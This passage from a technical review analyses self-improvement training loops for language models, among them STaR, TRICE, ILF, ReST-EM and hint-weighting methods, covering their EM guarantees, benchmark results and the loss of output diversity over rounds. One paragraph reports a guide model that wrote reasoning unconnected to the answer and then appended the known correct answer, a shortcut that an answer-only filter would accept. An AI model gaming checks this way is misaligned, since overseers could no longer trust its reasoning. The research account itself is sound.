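Each question therefore counts in proportion to the model's current success rate on it, just as it does when a developer trains on every success. A question the model never gets right has no weight, and Phan and colleagues write that the model "may 'give up'" on such questions.

Weighting by the success rate is a bias only if the goal is to maximise log-likelihood. If the goal is the highest average accuracy, it is correct in principle, though it makes learning slow where the model is weakest. But STaR also departs from its own objective by taking the model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, training for many steps on a fixed set of rationales, and mixing in hinted rationales without weights.

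Phan and colleagues found that reusing a fixed set led to memorisation. On 27 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, most of which had 150 training questions, STaR ended with a loss below 0.06 for an entire rationale. At that point the model reproduces nearly the same rationales in the next round, so it cannot find better ones and is unlikely to solve the questions it has missed.

TRICE stores one rationale for each question, initially written by a model that may see the correct answer. At each step, the current model attempts a question without a hint. If it succeeds, the new rationale replaces the stored one; otherwise, the model trains on the old one. Hard questions therefore remain in training, but their rationales become outdated, since a question with a 1% success rate gets a new rationale only about once in a hundred attempts.

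TRICE also subtracts the new attempt's gradient, scaled by an estimate of the current success rate. The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient, because the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. It reduces noise and lets the model learn from failed attempts by lowering their probability.

The comparison used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. Phan and colleagues trained a set of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's weights alone. These results come from runs without human-written rationales:

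| Method | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | Training questions with a valid rationale | GSM8K accuracy | Training questions with a valid rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 91.6% | 53.5% | 80.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | – | 77.9% | – |
| TRICE without the subtraction | 67.8% | 98.7% | 72.8% | 98.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 98.8% | 74.7% | 98.8% |

Rejection sampling draws several attempts per question from the current model and trains on the successes. The TRICE paper concludes that TRICE beats rejection sampling, but rejection sampling scored three points higher on GSM8K. Like STaR, rejection sampling gets no training data from a question when every attempt fails, so STaR's low score on GSM8K is probably due more to memorised rationales than to the questions it missed in training.

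Even TRICE cannot train on a question until it has one correct rationale, and Phan and colleagues leave questions without one out of the gradient. This makes the initial hint important, because if the hinted model also fails, TRICE drops the question, as STaR does.

### The tasks that ILF's code study lost

ILF's stated objective gives every task equal weight, as TRICE's does. In the code variant, Chen and colleagues drew 30 revisions per task and kept one that passed. If a share w of a task's revisions pass, the chance that the task enters the training set is

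1 − (1 − w)³⁰

The chance that a task gets at least one passing revision is 99.8% if its pass rate is 19% (the refiner's average), 45% if its pass rate is 2%, and zero if the refiner cannot repair it. STaR's gradient would weight these tasks by 0.19, 0.02 and 0. The code variant therefore weights hard and easy tasks much more evenly than STaR's gradient does, but it still lost the 50 tasks that had no passing revision.

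The lost tasks probably had the programs with the most bugs, because the refiner's pass rate fell as critiques named more bugs. Annotators had written a working repair for each of these tasks, so Chen and colleagues could have trained on the human repair wherever the refiner failed, much as TRICE falls back on a stored rationale. Their comparison with human repairs does not show how much this would have helped, because it used repairs for the same 78 tasks the refiner had solved.

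### Reasoning written towards a known answer

Phan and colleagues found that a model can misuse an answer it has been shown. Before settling on TRICE, they trained a separate model, the guide, to write rationales while seeing the answer. They weighted each rationale by the ratio of the unhinted model's probability to the guide's, and some runs ended with empty rationales. Each token multiplies the weight by a ratio that is usually below one, so short texts tend to get more weight than long ones. Adding exact importance weights to ILF could favor short refinements for the same reason.

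When careful tuning prevented this, the guide learned another shortcut. It produced reasoning like the unhinted model's, then added the correct answer whether or not the reasoning supported it. In one run, the guide's reasoning was only 0.61 nats from the unhinted model's, but its final answer was 42.5 nats away. Given the same reasoning, the unhinted model would typically have written that answer less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A filter that checks only the answer would accept all such examples. Zelikman and colleagues found milder failures in their own model's rationales, such as on-topic statements that were not arguments for the answer.

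More recent models still rely on the text they are shown. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave Qwen3 models worked solutions to competition-style problems that the models had failed twelve times. Accuracy rose from 0–3% to 41–64%, depending on model size. Of the answers that the solution turned from wrong to right, a third closely reproduced it and only 45.7% were self-contained derivations. On another set of problems, not selected for difficulty, the figures were 10.0% and 87.5%. Developers most need hints on the hardest problems, where a model given the solution is least likely to derive the answer itself.

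Qiu and Agarwal also ran a small test that resembles refine-then-imitate training. GPT-5.6 Sol located the error in a wrong answer and wrote an instruction for fixing it. A copy of the student then continued from the faulty passage, with the instruction and the correct solution in its prompt. The researchers kept only continuations that were correct and self-contained, and fine-tuned the student on them without the instruction or the solution. The student became better at predicting held-out corrections, but not reliably better at recovering from errors or solving the original problems.

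Training only on these corrections lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 7.25 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.42 points for the 8-billion one. The test used only 125 and 102 questions, and the untrained models already solved 86–92% of the held-out ones, so there was little room for improvement. The student also trained to continue from a faulty passage, whereas ILF trains it to write a whole correct answer. Still, the result suggests that a student can learn to predict corrections without learning to use them.

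Hints can also end up in the training text itself, as in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), where a tutor's hints appear inside the reasoning that students learn from. Students exposed to more hints wrote more hints to themselves and repeated themselves more often. A student trained on correct reasoning without hints wrote none in 1,440 samples. The self-written hints were worded differently from the tutor's and came at points where the model was uncertain what to write next, so they may be useful cues as well as leftovers from training. *ViCuR* (2026) checks for leakage more crudely, by counting how often the word "Hint" appears in the student's answers.

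### Giving hints and correcting for them

One way to reduce copying is to reveal less of the solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains with hints that summarise the steps of a reference solution without the final answer. For example, one of its problems is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. A hint could state that b + 7 must divide 56, leaving the model to find that b is 21 or 49 and add them to get 70. A correct answer then still shows that the model did some of the reasoning itself.

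The other way is to correct the weights. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) give a model the opening of a reference solution as a hint after it has failed a problem 64 times, then weight each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. They prove that the exact weights for whole answers average p/q over successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) over failures, where p is the success rate without the hint and q the rate with it. In the four-output example, with the refiner column as the hinted model, p is 0.1 and q is 0.7, so successes count for a seventh as much as before and failures three times as much.

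As p approaches zero, the successes that hints produce lose almost all their weight, so on the hardest problems the correction removes most of what the hint had to teach, as Song and colleagues' weights do with critiques. The results fit this account. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in per cent for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The baseline in the middle row is a reimplementation of POPE, which keeps the hint in the prompt during training and relies on the skill to carry over:

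| Method | Benchmarks, 7B | Benchmarks, 3B | Benchmarks, 1.5B | Hard training problems, 7B | Hard training problems, 3B | Hard training problems, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Hints, no correction (POPE) | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Hints with correction | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The corrected method did best on the benchmarks at every model size. But with the 3-billion-parameter model, it barely improved on the hard problems it had trained on, while POPE solved them six times as often as ordinary GRPO. The two smaller models had only one training run each, so the benchmark differences of one or two points at those sizes are uncertain.

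Song and colleagues had found that importance weights made training with critiques unstable. The weights may have worked for Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues because of two choices. They use the shortest opening that produces at least one success in eight attempts, which keeps the two distributions close. They also apply the ratio to each token separately, which is more stable than multiplying the ratios over a whole answer but only approximates the exact correction.

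### Problems that no attempt solves

Self-taught loops have mostly dealt with unsolved problems by changing what the model trains on. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Re-ReST, which uses feedback from the environment to repair an agent's failed attempts instead of discarding them. This is close to ILF with an automatic critic. *SwS* (2025) selects problems on which accuracy stays below 50% and declines during a preliminary round of reinforcement learning. It then uses them as seeds for new practice problems.

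A longer hint does not always work better than a shorter one. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model successively longer stretches of worked reasoning as hints and found that 36–50% of problems needed no hint. On 68–75% of problems, a longer hint sometimes turned a success back into a failure. Finding the shortest hint that works therefore does not guarantee that longer ones will work too.

Claims to have solved previously unsolved problems need a fair comparison. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that its method solved close to 10% of 1,346 problems that its best reinforcement learning baseline had never solved in four million attempts. But the researchers chose those problems because the baseline had failed them, so a second run of the same baseline would probably solve some too. A problem also counted as solved after a single success, so the model may not be able to solve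 it reliably.

Qiu and Agarwal's results show how large that gap can be. Their main method is on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the student that sees the solution scores the student's answers. They trained on problems that the student, with its separate thinking mode switched off, had failed in all twelve initial attempts. After about 16 passes, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose by 25 to 48 percentage points. On a stricter set of problems, each with sixteen confirmed failures, the trained models succeeded in only 3–7% of single attempts. That set was small and allowed few training updates, so longer training might do better.

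When the copy had its thinking mode on and the student did not, a copy that saw only the problem usually taught the student at least as well as one that also saw the solution. After 100 updates, students of the problem-only copy scored 15.2 points higher on average with the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points higher with the 8-billion one. In both cases, the copy writes no reasoning and only scores the student's answers under a prompt that turns the thinking mode on. The gains were associated more with that setting than with the solution. Qiu and Agarwal suspect that some of the gain comes from making the model's thinking-mode behaviour easier to elicit with the mode off, but they have not established the mechanism. The matching control for ILF would train a student on revisions that the refiner wrote without critiques, with the same selection and the same number of examples.

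## Repeating the procedure

After one round of ILF, a developer can repeat the procedure with the improved student. Scheurer and colleagues write their algorithm for any number of rounds, although their main results come from a single one. The expectation-maximisation argument behind reward-weighted regression shows that repeated rounds never make the student worse, provided that each round draws its training data from one particular distribution. ILF draws its data from a different distribution, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

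### Why an exact loop cannot get worse

Let O be a variable that equals 1 when an output is good, with a probability that rises with the reward:

P(O = 1 | x) = exp(β(R(x) − 1))

At β = 2, this counts A as good 14% of the time, B 37% of the time, and C and D always. The student's chance of producing a good output is the average over everything it might write:

P_θ = Σₓ πθ(x | c) exp(β(R(x) − 1))

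For the base model in the four-output example, P_θ is 0.29. Reward-weighted regression raises log P_θ by way of a lower bound, and Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, use the same bound for language models. The gap between log P_θ and the bound L is a KL divergence. For any distribution q over outputs,

log P_θ = L(q, θ) + KL(q, p_θ)

L(q, θ) = Σₓ q(x) log [ πθ(x | c) exp(β(R(x) − 1)) / q(x) ]

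Here p_θ is the posterior, the student's distribution tilted by the reward. Substituting P_θ p_θ(x) for πθ(x | c) exp(β(R(x) − 1)) in L gives the identity. In each round, the E-step sets q to p_θ, which makes the KL term zero, and the M-step then raises L by fine-tuning the student on samples from q.

Together the two steps give

log P_new ≥ L(q, θ_new) ≥ L(q, θ_old) = log P_old

The equality on the right holds because the E-step closed the gap between L and log P_old. The middle inequality holds if fine-tuning did not worsen the fit to q, and the left inequality holds because L is a lower bound.

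Even when both steps are exact, the guarantee covers only the average of log P_θ over the training prompts, so one prompt can get worse while others improve. It also concerns exp(βR) rather than R, so a student that cannot match q could in principle lose average reward.

### Tilting again and again

An exact E-step tilts the current student by exp(βR), and a perfect M-step copies the result. After k rounds at β = 2, the student is therefore proportional to π0(x | c) exp(2kR(x)):

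| Rounds | A (wrong) | B (partly right) | C (right, plain) | D (right, odd) | Average reward | P_θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

C stays nine times as likely as D in every row.

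Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had image generators in mind, where a user picks one of several pictures and the picked pictures end up in the next model's training data. If users choose among very many candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(R), t rounds of retraining are equivalent to a single round of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round. In the example, the student is 0.30 nats from the base model after one round and 1.06 after two, although β is 2 in both rounds.

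They also show that the average of exp(R) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(R). The loop slows as the outputs' rewards become more similar and stops when they all have the same reward. Its limit is the initial model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, as in the last row of the table.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* proves convergence for tasks with many steps when the weights are the rewards themselves. The proof requires positive rewards, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, and a student that can represent any policy. With finitely many situations and actions, the error then stays below a bound that shrinks by a fixed factor each round. The proof excludes exponential weights because a non-linear change to the reward can change which policy is best. This is not a problem when each complete answer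 has one fixed reward, since exp(βR) then ranks the answers in the same order as R. The theorem establishes that all the probability ends up on optimal actions, but not how it is divided among them. Ferbach and colleagues' result shows that the initial model determines this division.

Ferbach and colleagues also analyse a loop that mixes reference data into every round. If half of each training set in the example came from the original base model, the loop would settle at A 0.34, B 0.22, C 0.39 and D 0.04, with an average reward of 0.55. The mixture keeps the student near its starting point, but the average reward is only slightly more than half of the maximum.

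### What critiques do to the guarantee

In ILF, q is the distribution of selected refinements. If selection tilts the refiner column at β = 2, q gives D a probability of 0.64, whereas the exact E-step would give it 0.03. The divergence KL(q, p_θ) is 1.63 nats, so L starts 1.63 below log P_old and the equality in the chain above fails. What remains is

log P_new ≥ log P_old + [ L(q, θ_new) − L(q, θ_old) ] − KL(q, p_θ_old)

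The bracketed term is how much closer fine-tuning brings the student to q, measured by KL(q, πθ). The bound guarantees improvement only if this term is larger than the gap. The base model starts 2.73 nats from q, so the student has to get within 1.10 nats of q to meet that condition.

A student that copied q perfectly would have P_θ of 0.93, compared with 0.52 after an exact round. ILF can do much better than exact reweighting because the refinements are good, not because of the EM theorem. A developer can still argue that each round improves the student if the selected refinements are better on average than the student's own answers, the judge's scores track real quality, and the student fits the refinements closely. For small updates, the one-step argument for forward KL replaces the close-fit condition.

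The first condition gets harder to meet as the student improves. If the refiner's output did not depend on the draft, q would be the same every round, and the student's average reward would stay at 0.94 after round one. Exact reweighting starts more slowly but passes that level in round four. For later rounds of ILF to help, either better drafts must lead to better refinements or the refiner must improve.

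The gap also allows the odds between C and D to change, and the result depends on which model does the refining. The first case is a separate refiner that stays the same throughout. In the earlier breakdown of the refiner column, critiques turned 35% of right drafts into D. If the other 65% end as C, then once the student drafts only right answers, the refinements settle at 65% C and 35% D, regardless of the base model's odds.

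If the student is its own refiner, the shift can compound. Suppose that critiques only double the odds of D against C relative to the student's current odds, and that the student then learns the new odds:

| Rounds | D's share of right answers, exact reweighting | D's share, student as refiner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 10% | 47% |
| 4 | 10% | 64% |
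| 10 | 10% | 99% |

Selection does not prevent this drift. P_θ does not depend on how C and D divide the probability, so the drift would not change the quantity that EM tracks.

### ILF over two and three rounds

Scheurer and colleagues tested repeated rounds on summaries, with 100 refinements per round. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 refinements, had this student summarise 100 new posts, and collected critiques of those summaries. Text-davinci-001 again wrote the revisions, because the fine-tuned GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. A third round repeated the process. The comparison models trained on the same total number of refinements, all from the first round. Evaluators then chose between the two models' summaries:

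| How the multi-round model trained | How the comparison model trained | Rounds | Win rate of multi-round model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from the previous student | Continued from the first student | 2 | 53.2% |
| Continued from the previous student | From GPT-3 | 2 | 49.4% |
| Continued from the previous student | From GPT-3 | 3 | 50.9% |
| From GPT-3, on all rounds' refinements | From GPT-3 | 2 | 48.9% |
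| From GPT-3, on all rounds' refinements | From GPT-3 | 3 | 55.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so only the last is clearly above 50%. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that a student that continues training on new refinements forgets what it learned from old ones, and that starting from GPT-3 on the pooled data avoids this. The EM argument allows for such forgetting, because each round used new posts and an M-step on new prompts does nothing to preserve the fit on earlier ones. But Scheurer and colleagues point out that forgetting does not explain why the pooled data helped after three rounds and not after two, and they mention the training settings as another possible cause.

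The 55.6% result also did not come from a run of the full loop. The student that wrote the third-round drafts had trained continuously, and the model that won had not written any of them. The drafts may also have got worse after round one, since a student trained on only 100 refinements summarised less well than text-davinci-001, which wrote the first drafts. The second round therefore began with a weaker drafting model and the same refiner, which makes it an unfavourable test of whether the loop improves itself.

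### Gains and plateaus without critiques

More evidence comes from loops that filter the student's own answers. In ReST-EM, a method from Singh and colleagues, a PaLM 2 model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems. In each round, the researchers keep up to ten correct answers per problem and fine-tune the original model on them, so only the data carries over between rounds.

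If the weights are rewards of 0 and 1, the exact theory predicts that a second round changes nothing, because every answer already passes the filter after a perfect first round. Any later gain has to come from factors the theory leaves out, such as imperfect fitting, problems with no correct answer in the first batch, and generalisation to new problems.

Repeating the procedure helped somewhat in mathematics, where the largest model scored 41.0% on the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, so repetition added slightly more than extra sampling did. In coding, most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds lowered the scores on both the original test and HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising while these scores fell, and Singh and colleagues suspect that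 the model overfit the small set of coding problems.

They also compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest one. The two did about equally well on the original coding test, but restarting did much better on HumanEval. Together with the 55.6% result for ILF, this is modest evidence that later rounds should change the data but restart from the original model.

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, did continue from the latest student. They kept the amount of data constant, with 2,000 correct solutions per round and at most one per question, and replaced the whole set every time. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions from GSM8K:

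| Model after | Gemma-2-2B, one attempt | Gemma-2-2B, any of 20 attempts | Gemma-2-9B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.9% | 76.0% | 66.4% |
| Round 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| Round 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| Round 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Round 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% | – |

With 500 questions, each single-attempt figure for the smaller model has a standard error of about two points. The first round clearly helped, but the gains after the second round are too small to distinguish from noise. Costello and colleagues conclude that filtering for correctness prevents the collapse that others have seen when models train on their own unfiltered text. The stable 20-attempt figures show that the model could still solve these problems. Costello and colleagues also claim that the model stayed diverse, but the figures are weaker evidence for this because twenty copies of one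 correct solution would score as well as twenty different ones.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran longer loops on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared fine-tuning on correct answers, training on pairs of right and wrong answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and alternating between the two. Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. The largest gain from fine-tuning alone was on GSM8K, where LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.9%.

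Wu and colleagues then took the problems that the first-round Mistral-7B model got wrong but later versions solved, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the additional rounds made the model better at picking answers it could already produce, which is what repeated tilting would do. The test is too easy for the CommonsenseQA benchmark, since random guessing among five options would almost certainly succeed within 64 tries. It is more convincing for mathematics and code, and the result agrees with what Cui and colleagues found for distillation from a teacher.

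### What happens to variety

Wu and colleagues also measured the variety of 50 sampled answers per problem by counting distinct phrases, comparing meanings in an embedding space and, for mathematics, counting distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds for both correct and wrong answers. The fall among correct answers is more informative, because an exact loop removes wrong answers without changing the relative proportions of equally good ones.

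Sampling temperature is one likely cause. Developers usually generate training data at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Wu and colleagues used 0.75. If that temperature applied to whole outputs, it would raise each output's probability to the power 1/0.75 before renormalising. In the example, D's share of the right answers would fall from 10% to 5% after one round, 2% after two and 0.5% after three, even without selection by the judge. Finite samples have a similar effect, because an answer that never appears in one round's data becomes rarer in the next.

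*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) isolated the effect of temperature by training GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds without selection. Every measure of word variety fell when the training text was sampled at a temperature of 0.70 and rose at 1.25, but the measures disagreed at 1. There, the last model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first in samples of 13,000 words, but two words picked at random from its text were about half as likely to be the same. It had lost rare words and relied less on the most common ones. Fine-tuning on human text could produce the same pattern while improving the model's predictions, so the pattern alone is not a sign of damage.

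Any claim that repeated training reduces variety therefore needs to specify how variety is measured. In the table above where the student is its own refiner, the balance between C and D becomes more even for three rounds, then less even. A developer who measured evenness after round three would report a gain in variety, although the same drift ends with D at 99%.

In other loops, both the problems and the answers lose variety. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) studies models that handle images and text over five rounds of training on their own answers. Hard questions made up a shrinking share of the data, and the answers became shorter, though drawing more samples per question slowed the shortening. ILF keeps one refinement per prompt, which limits the decline in hard questions, but if developers drop the same unsolved prompts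 every round, the student never trains on them.

*R-Diverse* (2026) studies self-play, in which a model also generates its own practice problems. With the earlier method R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. With a version that penalised recycling old problems and detected problems that practised the same skill in different words, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6. *DIVE* (2025) compares ordinary iterative self-improvement with a variant designed to preserve variety. The ordinary version was less varied in every round on six measures, and the difference grew each round.

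The choice of training data may matter as much as the number of rounds. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 models from the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. Two lines of Olmo 3 models went through the same sequence of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on different data, and lost different amounts of variety. The loss was in the models' weights and did not come from the format of their written reasoning. ILF trains on refinements, so a developer could track variety before any fine-tuning by comparing each round's selected refinements with the previous round's.
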